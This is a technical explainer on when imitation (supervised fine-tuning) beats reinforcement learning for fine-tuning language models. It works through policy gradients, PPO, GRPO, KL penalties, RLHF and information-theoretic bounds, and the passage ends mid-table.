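# When imitation beats reinforcement learning in fine-tuning language models, and when reinforcement learning is worth its instability

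## Two ways to fine-tune a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The version of OpenAI's GPT-2 used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A program generates text by drawing one token according to the computed probabilities, appending it to the text and running the network again. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training that turns the network into a summariser, an assistant or a solver of mathematics problems.

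Developers fine-tune language models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, the model learns to copy example texts. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own texts and learns from the score each one receives. Reinforcement learning costs more and breaks down more easily, and since the first experiments with human feedback, some practitioners have argued that imitation is the better choice whenever the target is simple. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning are on tasks where people can judge a result more easily than they can produce one, such as writing a good summary or a correct proof. The update rules for the two methods are more alike than their names suggest.

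### Learning from reference texts

Imitation needs a set of prompts, each paired with a reference text that shows what the model should write. Let x be a prompt and y = (y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) the tokens of its reference text. Let sₜ be the prompt followed by the first t − 1 tokens of the text. The model π gives the next reference token the probability π(yₜ | sₜ), and the probability of the whole text, π(y | x), is the product of these token probabilities.

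Training should make that product large, but it is awkward to handle. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, works out that a model with its probability spread evenly over 32,000 tokens would give a particular nine-token sentence a probability of about 2.84 × 10⁻⁴¹. Logarithms turn the product into a sum of ordinary numbers (−10.37 for each of those nine tokens), and a minus sign turns the task into the minimising of a loss:

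L = −( log π(y₁ | s₁) + log π(y₂ | s₂) + … + log π(yₙ | sₙ) )

This is also the loss of pretraining. Fine-tuning applies it to fewer and better texts, and usually counts only the tokens of the answer.

Each update computes the gradient of the loss and moves every parameter of the network a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Germany is", the reference token is "Berlin", and the model currently gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.2 and "Munich" 0.1. The network's last layer produces one raw score per token. The update pushes the score of "Berlin" up with a strength of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and pushes every other score down with a strength equal to its token's current probability, which is 0.1 for "Munich". These pushes shrink to zero as the probability of "Berlin" approaches 1. Every position in the reference text contributes a correction like this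 to the same update, computed with the earlier reference tokens as context even if the model would have written different ones.

Supervised fine-tuning is the same idea as behaviour cloning in robotics, in which a machine learns to act from records of an expert's actions. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws this parallel and notes that neither supervised fine-tuning nor behaviour cloning relies on an explicit reward.

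### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning doesn't use a reference text. Practitioners call the model a policy because it chooses an action (the next token) in each situation (the text so far). Given a prompt x, the policy writes a complete output y. A person, another network, or a program that checks answers then scores the output with a single number, the reward r(x, y).

The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible outputs of π(y | x) × r(x, y). No computer could list all those outputs. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and with that substitution the gradient of the expected reward becomes an average over outputs that the policy itself produces:

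∇J = E( r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x) ), with y sampled from π

Here J is the expected reward, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and E is an average, which sampling can estimate. The procedure is to sample an output, obtain its reward, multiply the gradient of the output's log-probability by that reward, and take a step. This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, is little more than this procedure. Because the reward is only a multiplier, it does not have to be differentiated and can come from a human verdict, a unit test or a formula. The drawback is that the same multiplier applies to every token of the output, good or bad.

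In this raw form the estimate is very noisy. Suppose the policy samples two outputs with rewards of 0.8 and 0.9. Both multipliers are positive, so both updates make their output more likely, and the update for the better output is only slightly stronger. Subtracting a baseline of 0.85 first changes the multipliers to −0.05 and +0.05, so the updates make the worse output less likely and the better one more likely. The subtraction does not bias the estimate as long as the baseline does not depend on which output the policy sampled, because probabilities sum to one and the baseline's contributions therefore cancel on average. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. A natural baseline is the policy's expected reward from the current point in the text, which is often predicted by another trained network, the value function.

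Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so practitioners often take several steps on each batch of outputs, but after the first step the outputs come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by a ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), maximising this quantity without a constraint would lead to an excessively large update. PPO therefore clips the ratio to a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, and uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. With that band, once a token with a positive advantage has become 1.2 times as likely as it was when sampled, raising its probability further brings no gain from that batch.

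The value function is typically about as large as the policy, so PPO takes a lot of memory and compute to run. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which removes the value function. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same question (64 in the DeepSeek experiments) and calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the version for checkable rewards, in which a program returns 1 for an answer equivalent to the known one and 0 for any other. If 16 of 64 outputs are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO otherwise uses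 the same clipped update as PPO.

Most of these systems also charge the policy for straying. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward r with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

where ρ is the model before reinforcement learning and β sets the price. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the charge is known as the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for it. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps the policy within the range of texts on which the reward means anything. In their experiments on style it also did part of the job itself, because the human judges rated only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

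The penalty still lets the policy move far from the starting model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set β to 0.05, and its final summariser with 1.3 billion parameters reached a divergence of 18. A typical summary was e¹⁸, or about 66 million, times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting model. Over forty tokens, that is a factor of roughly 1.6 per token, and the total penalty was 0.9 units of reward. PPO systems usually subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss.

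### The three stages of RLHF

Both OpenAI teams wanted to optimise for human judgement, but they sampled too many outputs for people to score each one. Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled outputs to train each policy with PPO, and Stiennon and colleagues used one million. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, instead scores outputs with a reward model, a network that predicts how people would judge them.

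The recipe took its standard form with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. In the first step, imitation, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts.

In the next stage the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻. The reward model trains on these pairs with the loss

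−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

in which σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards mean a predicted preference of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 means about 88 per cent. Training the reward model is itself ordinary supervised learning, with human choices as the labels.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which PPO trained the imitation model to maximise the reward model's output, minus a KL penalty, on about 31,000 further prompts for which nobody had written or ranked responses. So when researchers report that RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning, they are usually comparing imitation alone with imitation plus two more stages that add human data.

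### The same update with different weights

Set side by side, the two updates differ in only two places:

Imitation: 1 × ∇ log π(y | x), with y from the reference texts

Policy gradient: (reward − baseline) × ∇ log π(y | x), with y from the policy itself

*DeepSeekMath* classifies a family of methods by where the texts come from and by the coefficient on each gradient. Imitation is off-policy because its texts come from elsewhere, while the policy gradient is on-policy because the current model has just produced its texts. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), another survey, counts imitation as off-policy even when an earlier model wrote the references. The coefficient for imitation is 1, so imitation weights every reference text equally and cannot mark any as bad, whereas in the policy gradient a negative advantage makes an output less likely.

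Imitation resembles reinforcement learning only up to a point. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrote the imitation gradient as an average over the policy's own samples. In this form, the reward is 1 for an exact copy of the reference text and 0 for everything else, multiplied by 1/π(y | x). If the policy would produce the reference text once in a billion tries, the reward is multiplied by a billion to compensate. Wu and colleagues regard this factor as a defect that makes training unstable and harms generalisation. But it also reflects a strength of imitation, which is that a model can learn from a text it would almost never write itself. The factor appears only in the rewritten gradient, because in practice the program reads the reference text from a file instead of sampling until the policy produces it.

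*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) raises a different objection to the constant weight, which is that a text the model has already mastered gets the same coefficient as one it cannot produce at all. The coefficient is the same, but the gradient it multiplies shrinks as the model's probabilities approach 1, as with "Berlin" above, so a mastered text changes the model very little.

Later experiments also use direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains on the same pairs of preferred and rejected texts as a reward model but skips the reward model and the sampling. In Patel's presentation its loss for one pair is

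−log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / ρ(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / ρ(y⁻ | x) ) )

This is the reward-model loss, except that the policy's log-probability relative to the starting model replaces the reward. Dividing by ρ serves the same purpose as the KL penalty.

### Reward model or reinforcement learning?

OpenAI presented its early results as a case for moving beyond imitation, writing in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that reinforcement learning could correct mistakes that supervised learning would not catch. Stiennon and colleagues identified three specific problems with the supervised loss: it does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, it rewards copying bad references as well as good ones, and it trains the model to continue other people's text when the model will later have to continue its own. Their human judges preferred the RLHF summaries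 to those of much larger models trained by imitation alone, and to the human-written references.

That result does not show which part of the system produced it. RLHF combines a model of human preferences, trained by supervised learning, with a method for maximising a score over whole texts. These two ideas are largely unrelated, and the method would work the same way with any other score. Next-token training alone had already produced GPT-2 and GPT-3, so it was not obvious that reinforcement learning was needed, especially if people can point to the individual tokens that are wrong.

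In the 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues tested a simple alternative to PPO that uses no reinforcement learning. They sampled many summaries from an imitation model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. At equal average reward, human judges found these summaries about as good as those from PPO. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the reward model, although the procedure takes a lot of compute because it generates many candidates for each summary. The paper doesn't include a fair test of imitation. Labellers had spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons, and the team judged it prohibitively expensive to spend similar time on high-quality demonstrations. The 2019 and 2020 papers therefore don't establish how much of the gain came from having a reward model and how much from reinforcement learning itself.

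## How much each method learns from one example

In imitation, the model is given a text to reproduce, while in reinforcement learning it receives only a score for what it has written. The case for imitation rests largely on that difference, which information theory can quantify. The less likely an observation seemed beforehand, the more information it carries. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a one-in-1,024 event carries ten.

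### A right answer or a verdict

Take a question with exactly one right answer, and let p be the pass rate, which here is the probability that the policy samples that answer. If p also stands for how strongly the model expected the answer, then seeing the answer can teach it up to

−log₂ p bits

In reinforcement learning the policy makes a guess and learns only whether the guess passed. A pass has probability p and carries −log₂ p bits. A failure has probability 1 − p and carries −log₂(1 − p) bits, which is close to nothing when the model nearly always fails. The average of the two is the binary entropy:

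H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) proves that any update computed from one sampled output and a pass-or-fail reward learns at most one bit, however long the output is.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass or fail, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The first row roughly describes an untrained model guessing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. In that case, the answer carries about 92,000 times as much information as the verdict.

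On average, seeing the correct answer gives a model at least as much information as a verdict on its guess, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict. The last row seems to put reinforcement learning ahead, as would any row with a pass rate above one half, because the middle column gives the surprise of one particular outcome and the right-hand column gives an average over two. A model that gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.9 learns only 0.15 bits on seeing that this answer is right but at least 3.3 bits on seeing that another one is, so it learns at least 0.47 bits on average. The answer and the verdict give equal information on average when there are only two possible answers, but if there are three, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the answer gives 1.49 bits on average and the verdict on a sampled guess gives 0.91.

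The bounds also leave out the work of finding the answer. A policy with a pass rate of 1/100,000 needs 100,000 samples on average to find a correct one. A developer could then use that sample as a reference text and gain the 16.6 bits, but averaged over the whole search, that is 0.00017 bits per sample, about what reinforcement learning gets. *sft v rl* makes this point more generally. Imitation is efficient because another source, usually a person or a stronger model, has already done the searching.

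*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, illustrates the bounds with a small neural network trained to memorise one number out of N. With the right number as the training target, the network needed 2 episodes whatever the size of N. With a pass-or-fail reward, it needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. This follows almost directly from the set-up, since a learner that can only guess has to try about as many numbers as there are. The blogger also tried a reward that grew as the guess came closer to the target, which should carry more information per episode, but the network did far worse, taking 7,004 episodes for N = 10 and reaching the 10,000-episode limit for the larger sizes. The blogger's explanation is that the network settled for partial credit. A second version of the experiment, with language models, failed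 because only 3 of 120 runs converged and none of those used imitation, so the results illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence about language models.

### Estimates for whole training runs

John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, applied this kind of counting to real training runs in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the network's weight matrices and trains a much smaller pair of matrices alongside each one. The rank sets the size of the pair. Schulman wanted to know how small the pairs could be and still hold what the model had to learn.

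Schulman's argument starts from the policy-gradient update, which multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by the advantage. The gradient of the log-probability depends only on the policy and the sampled output, so the update can carry information about the reward function only through the advantage, which is a single number. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, an episode supplies at most log₂ B bits of this information, however large the model is. Imitation, by contrast, can learn something from every token. For outputs thousands of tokens long, Schulman estimated the difference at a factor of about 1,000 per token.

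One run in the article used about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 32 sampled answers to each. At one bit per answer, that run could provide at most 320,000 bits. The smallest ordinary LoRA, of rank 1, adds about 3 million parameters to the model, so it should have had ample room. In the experiments with reinforcement learning, rank-1 LoRA did perform as well as training the entire network. With imitation on large instruction and reasoning datasets, low-rank LoRAs matched full training at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. Schulman also counted 5.3 million episodes, and so at most 5.3 million bits, in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning.

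These figures are upper bounds, as Schulman pointed out. A policy that never earns a reward has an advantage of zero every time and learns nothing. The estimate for imitation is also too high, because the usual loss of around one bit per token in language-model datasets measures the information a model would need to memorise the text, which is more than it needs to improve on new text. Schulman also limited the claim to policy gradients. A method that trained the model to predict how its environment responds could learn much more from each episode.

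The ceiling for reinforcement learning can fall further when several samples share a question. If the policy samples 32 answers to a question with one right answer, the rewards can reveal only which of the distinct answers was right, or that none was. That makes at most 33 possibilities, from which *sft v rl* derives a limit of log₂ 33, or about 5 bits, for the whole group. One pass through the 10,000 MATH problems then supplies at most about 50,000 bits instead of 320,000. The same post shows that designers can raise the limit by rewarding each token instead of only the finished output, which could supply as many bits as the output has tokens.

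Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, drew a starker comparison in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). At the start of pretraining, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Late in pretraining, the context makes most tokens fairly predictable, and Ord put the figure at about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong verdict provides at most one bit, and the model may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before receiving it. DeepSeek's R1 used some 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed that each attempt would use a million tokens. The resulting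 gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning ranges from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 1,000,000.

Ord cautioned that these numbers are upper limits, so a model does not necessarily learn more from the method with the higher limit. Graded rewards for partial success could carry more than one bit, although Ord doubted that a model could use more than a few. Some bits are also more useful than others, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of pretraining teaches details like the exact wording of a forum comment. Ord guessed that the shortage of information limits how broadly reinforcement learning improves a model much more than it limits how good the model becomes at the tasks it trains on.

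Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, so the comparison applies only roughly to fine-tuning. At Schulman's figure of one bit per token, a reference solution of 10,000 tokens would contain about 10,000 bits, while a verdict on an attempt of the same length would contain at most one. With a gap still this large, the success of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is hard to explain unless most of the 10,000 bits are of little use.

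### Noise and wasted samples

The bounds describe averages, but each update depends on the particular samples drawn. Suppose the pass rate is 0.01 and the policy samples 64 outputs. The probability of no successes is 0.99⁶⁴, or 53 per cent, and the probability of exactly one is 34 per cent. The expected number of successes is 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.80, so the random variation is larger than the quantity the update estimates. At a pass rate of one half, 64 samples would contain 32 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 4.

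GRPO, which compares each output with the others in its group, turns this into an all-or-nothing signal. If every output in the group fails, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if every output succeeds. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as

p^G + (1 − p)^G

where G is the size of the group. With p = 0.01 and G = 8 it is 92 per cent, so about twelve of every thirteen groups consume compute and contribute no gradient from the reward. When a group of 64 does contain a single success, that output gets an advantage of +7.9 and each failure gets −0.13. The update then strongly reinforces that one output, with all its accidental features. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, the policy would need about 300 samples at this pass rate and about 300,000 at a pass rate of 1/100,000.

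Wasted groups are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined the logs of a standard GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight and found groups with identical rewards in 58.77 per cent of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6 per cent early in the run to 61.8 per cent late in the run. The formula predicts such a rise once many problems have become easy, because at a pass rate of 0.9 all eight outputs succeed 43 per cent of the time. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), which studies runs that collapse, the share peaked at 85 per cent.

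Other calculations give the same middle range of pass rates. *SPEED-RL* (2025) proves that for a wide family of policy gradients, including PPO and GRPO, noise overwhelms the gradient as the pass rate approaches 0 or 100 per cent. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the range from the KL penalty, under which the ideal policy is the starting model with its successful outputs made more likely. If all outputs succeed or all fail, the starting model is already ideal and there is nothing to learn.

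*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to training. A group of eight outputs contains 16 pairs of one success and one failure when four outputs succeed, but only 7 when one does, so the method steers the pass rate towards one half. When a model mostly failed at a programming task, it restarted from the opening part of one of its successful attempts, and when it mostly succeeded, it restarted from part of a failed one. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software repairs, a model with 14 billion parameters matched the ordinary method's best score in half the time, and one with 32 billion got there 1.55 times as fast. The larger model's best score did not improve (0.422, against 0.426 for the ordinary method), so the gain was mainly in speed. Each configuration also seems to have been trained only once. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted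 for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) also reports, from a smaller test on an arithmetic puzzle, that choosing prompts with a pass rate near 0.5 worked better than aiming for 0.3 or 0.7.

Choosing better prompts does not help reinforcement learning with a task the policy never solves, because a pass rate of zero gives no gradient. The model can still learn such a task by imitation, but the signal is noisy because each reference text contains many choices that could have been made differently, and the model learns those too.

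### Thirteen parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks like the opposite of what bits per example alone would predict, which is that imitation should win easily wherever good reference texts exist. The paper introduces a very small form of LoRA that can change a whole network by training only a handful of numbers. Each number sets how strongly a fixed, random pattern of changes applies to the weight matrices. The researchers used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and averaged the results over three random seeds.

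| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes. Imitation worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues estimate that imitation needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does to reach the same performance.

They argue that a reward separates the relevant signal from everything else. Suppose the policy writes many solutions to word problems, some of which call the unknown quantity x and some of which check the arithmetic at the end. If x is equally common in right and wrong solutions, the updates for and against it cancel out over many samples. If checking is more common in right solutions, its updates add up. A reference solution doesn't show which of its details matter, so the imitation loss treats the letter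 x and the final check alike, and the model has to store both. An update with very little capacity then fills up with details that don't affect the answer. On this account, the reward supplies fewer bits than a reference solution, but nearly all of them concern the task.

However, the experiment does not measure how much either method learns from one example. Reinforcement learning went through 7,500 problems three times, sampling four solutions per problem each time, for a total of 90,000 solutions. The resulting 26-byte change shows that a small change was enough. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a different style, such as longer solutions.

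The size of the gain is also uncertain. In another set of tests in the same paper, run with a different set-up, the model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before training, and training 13 parameters raised this only to 91.8. Part of the 15-point improvement may therefore reflect the way the test was run. Harder tests in that set left more room for improvement, and the score on MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, rose from 64.6 to 74.6 per cent. The effect was weaker in Llama models, which needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform as well. The paper raises the possibility that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics.

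The fault may lie with the reference texts rather than with imitation itself. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained the same kind of tiny adapter by having a stronger model give token-by-token guidance on the small model's own outputs. After equal numbers of steps, this earned 10 per cent more reward on mathematics than direct reinforcement learning did. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a LoRA could match its teacher after copying the teacher's token probabilities on just 100 problems. A dense signal can evidently train a small update very well if little of the signal is irrelevant. In both studies, though, the teacher had learned by reinforcement learning, so the search for good solutions had already taken place.

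*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, extends the idea of a clean signal to explain why reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps. It attributes this speed to the fact that every bit of reward is about success. As further evidence, it says that imitating the model's own successful outputs works less well than a policy gradient, even though the imitation loss covers every token, but it gives no measurements. The extra tokens add no information in this case because the model wrote the outputs itself. Only which outputs passed is new, so both methods are limited to one bit per sample. The essay accepts that reinforcement learning can make only changes that take few bits to specify, and that the model needs a workable pass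 rate to begin with, which developers often provide through further next-token training on similar material.

### One answer or many

The largest gaps in this comparison come from targets with a single right answer, but many fine-tuning targets have more than one. A developer who wants positive film reviews, for example, will accept an immense number of texts, and the model may already write a positive review half the time.

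For a target like that, an example's value depends on how much it reveals about the property the developer wants. *sft v rl* shows that, under simplifying assumptions, one good example carries log₂(1/α) bits about the target, where α is the fraction of the model's outputs that already qualify. If half the model's reviews are already positive, a positive review written by a person carries one bit about tone, and a verdict on one of the model's own reviews also carries up to one bit. The advantage of 92,000 to 1 therefore disappears, and a GRPO group of eight would lack a gradient less than 1 per cent of the time.

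The written review still contains far more information in total. At one bit per token, a 50-token review has about 50 bits, but about 49 of them concern the plot, length and word choice. Those bits are useful if the reviews are well written and the developer wants the model to resemble them in every respect, but they are the irrelevant detail that Morris and colleagues describe if the developer wants to change only the tone.

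The argument that imitation learns more from each example is strongest when the target is a long, exact answer that the model would almost never produce, and weakest when it is a broad property that the model already shows half the time. A positive tone is one such property, and it is about as simple as a target gets, which counts against the claim that imitation suits simple targets. Even when both methods learn the same number of bits from an example, reinforcement learning takes more work because every output has to be generated and scored.

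The balance also shifts with the pass rate. Once 95 per cent of the reviews are positive, a verdict carries at most 0.29 bits, and two-thirds of the groups of eight contain only positive reviews. A property can also be easy to describe but rare. If one review in a thousand rhymes, a rhyming example carries about 10 bits about the target and a verdict carries about 0.01, so a developer who wants rhyming reviews has good reason to start with some examples.

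## What makes a training target simple

A training target can be simple in several ways, and the case for imitation is stronger for some of them than for others. Rhyme, for example, is simple to describe but hard for a model that seldom rhymes.

A training target can be simple for several reasons. The reference texts may show it fully, as when every answer must end with the same disclaimer and a few dozen examples are enough to show what the developer wants. Each error may lie in a single token that a reader can point to, such as a wrong date in a summary. The output may be so short, like a one-word label, that the model has nothing to plan. Or the best policy may follow directly from the reward, so that anyone who knows the scoring rule also knows what to write. This holds for a reward for reproducing a given sentence but not for a reward for valid proofs, because knowing how to check a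 proof is not enough to find one.

### When both methods lead to the same model

Suppose a program tests each output, and the starting model ρ passes with probability p. A developer samples many outputs, throws away the failures and trains the model to imitate the rest. These reference texts display the target fully, because passing the test is the only thing that sets them apart from the model's other outputs. With enough samples and a flexible enough network, the imitation loss is lowest when the model produces texts in the same proportions as the filtered set:

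ρ⁺(y | x) = ρ(y | x) / p if y passes, and 0 if it fails

This is the starting model conditioned on passing. Every passing text becomes 1/p times as likely as before, and the passing texts keep their proportions relative to one another. Because log(ρ⁺/ρ) is log(1/p) for every text the new model can produce, its KL divergence from the starting model is

KL(ρ⁺, ρ) = −log p

With natural logarithms, this distance from the starting model is 0.7 when half its outputs pass, 4.6 when one in 100 passes and 11.5 when one in 100,000 does. In bits, it is −log₂ p, where p is the fraction of outputs that pass. This is also the amount of information a model can learn from a right answer. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) explain in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that no other distribution whose outputs always pass is closer to the starting model.

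Reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty approaches the same distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the policy with the highest expected reward, after subtracting β times the divergence, is

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. They read this as Bayes' rule: the starting model is the prior belief, the reward supplies the evidence, and the ideal policy is the updated belief. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the formula multiplies the probability of each passing output by e^(1/β) and then rescales everything. For a starting pass rate of 0.01, the ideal policy changes with β as follows.

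| β | Factor for passing outputs | Pass rate of the ideal policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

As β shrinks further, the pass rate approaches 100 per cent and the divergence approaches 4.61, which is −log 0.01. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that in this limit the ideal policy becomes the conditioned model, which is also the target of filtered imitation.

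The result depends on the penalty, because without it a policy that always produces the same passing text earns the maximum reward, and nothing in the objective favours a more varied policy. Korbak and colleagues regard this collapse as a flaw in the objective, since it would occur even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They contrast it with a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise produce any text. Conditioning removes the texts with curses and preserves the relative probabilities of the rest. They argue that RLHF works because it brings the model close to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward, since other methods that aim at such a target without reinforcement learning give comparable results.

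A real network never matches the target exactly, and the two methods miss it in different ways. The imitation loss becomes large when the policy rarely produces some kind of passing text, so the policy tends to cover every kind and lets in some failures. Penalised reinforcement learning punishes failures heavily but does fairly little to restore passing texts that the policy has stopped producing. Kruszewski and colleagues trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check them, using a family of losses that ranges between these two extremes. Losses nearer the imitation end gave a better chance that at least one of 256 attempts would succeed, while losses nearer the reinforcement learning end gave a better chance for a single attempt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls such limiting results only suggestive of what happens in practice, and notes that an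 explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping the training early.

Imitation and reinforcement learning can produce the same model, but that model is also easier to reach for some targets than for others. If a fraction p of samples passes the filter, each reference text takes 1/p samples on average, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence from the original model. To move a model by filtering as far as PPO moved Stiennon and colleagues' summariser, a developer would need a test that one sample in 66 million passes. If people write the reference texts, imitation instead trains the model to write like those people.

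### Faults in single tokens

If a labeller can point to the mistake, scoring the whole text seems needlessly indirect. Suppose a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada" in the middle of a good paragraph. The labeller wants "Canada" to be less probable at that point, and a language model already computes that probability. In RLHF, however, the labeller says only that another paragraph was better. It takes many such comparisons to train a reward model to score false statements lower, and reinforcement learning then has to find which tokens to change.

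Marking the token would avoid both steps. The developer could raise the probability of tokens marked good and lower that of tokens marked bad. This amounts to reinforcement learning with a separate reward for every token and no need to look ahead. The mark can also convey more information, since picking out one faulty token among 40 conveys up to log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, while a preference between two paragraphs conveys at most one bit.

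But some judgements concern the whole text. A summary that leaves out the main event contains no bad token, and neither does a story that takes too long to start. Even in the Paris example, the word to change depends on the surrounding text. In an article about Canada, it is probably "Paris".

The conditioned model makes it possible to say exactly what a whole-text test requires of each token. By Bayes' rule, its probability for the next token is

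ρ⁺(token | text so far) = ρ(token | text so far) × P(pass | text so far, token) / P(pass | text so far)

where P(pass | …) is the chance that the starting model, continuing from there, will end up with a text that passes. A token should become more likely if it improves that chance. When the test is factual accuracy, "Canada" cuts the chance to zero, while most other tokens barely affect it. A mark on that one token therefore captures nearly everything the test has to teach about the sentence.

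With rhyme, by contrast, the right probability for a word depends on how good the model is at rhyming with it. Suppose a model is about to end the first line of a couplet and gives "day" and "orange" a probability of 0.1 each. It completes a rhyme 1 per cent of the time overall, but 5 per cent of the time after "day" and 0.1 per cent after "orange". Conditioned on completing the rhyme, the model gives "day" a probability of 0.5 and "orange" 0.01. No labeller would mark "orange" as an error, and to choose these probabilities a labeller would need to know how often the model finds a rhyme for each word.

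This difficulty affects token marks, but not imitation in general. Half of the couplets that pass the test have a first line ending in "day", so a model trained to imitate them learns the right probability without anyone having to calculate it. A target that concerns the whole text therefore does not require reinforcement learning if someone can supply enough texts that meet it.

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the marking idea in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Labellers read pairs of long answers by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to demanding questions about a document. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, gave reasons and chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9 per cent longer than just choosing the better answer. Llama then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each version and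 the next formed a preference pair for training with a loss related to DPO.

| Training data | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | 1377 |
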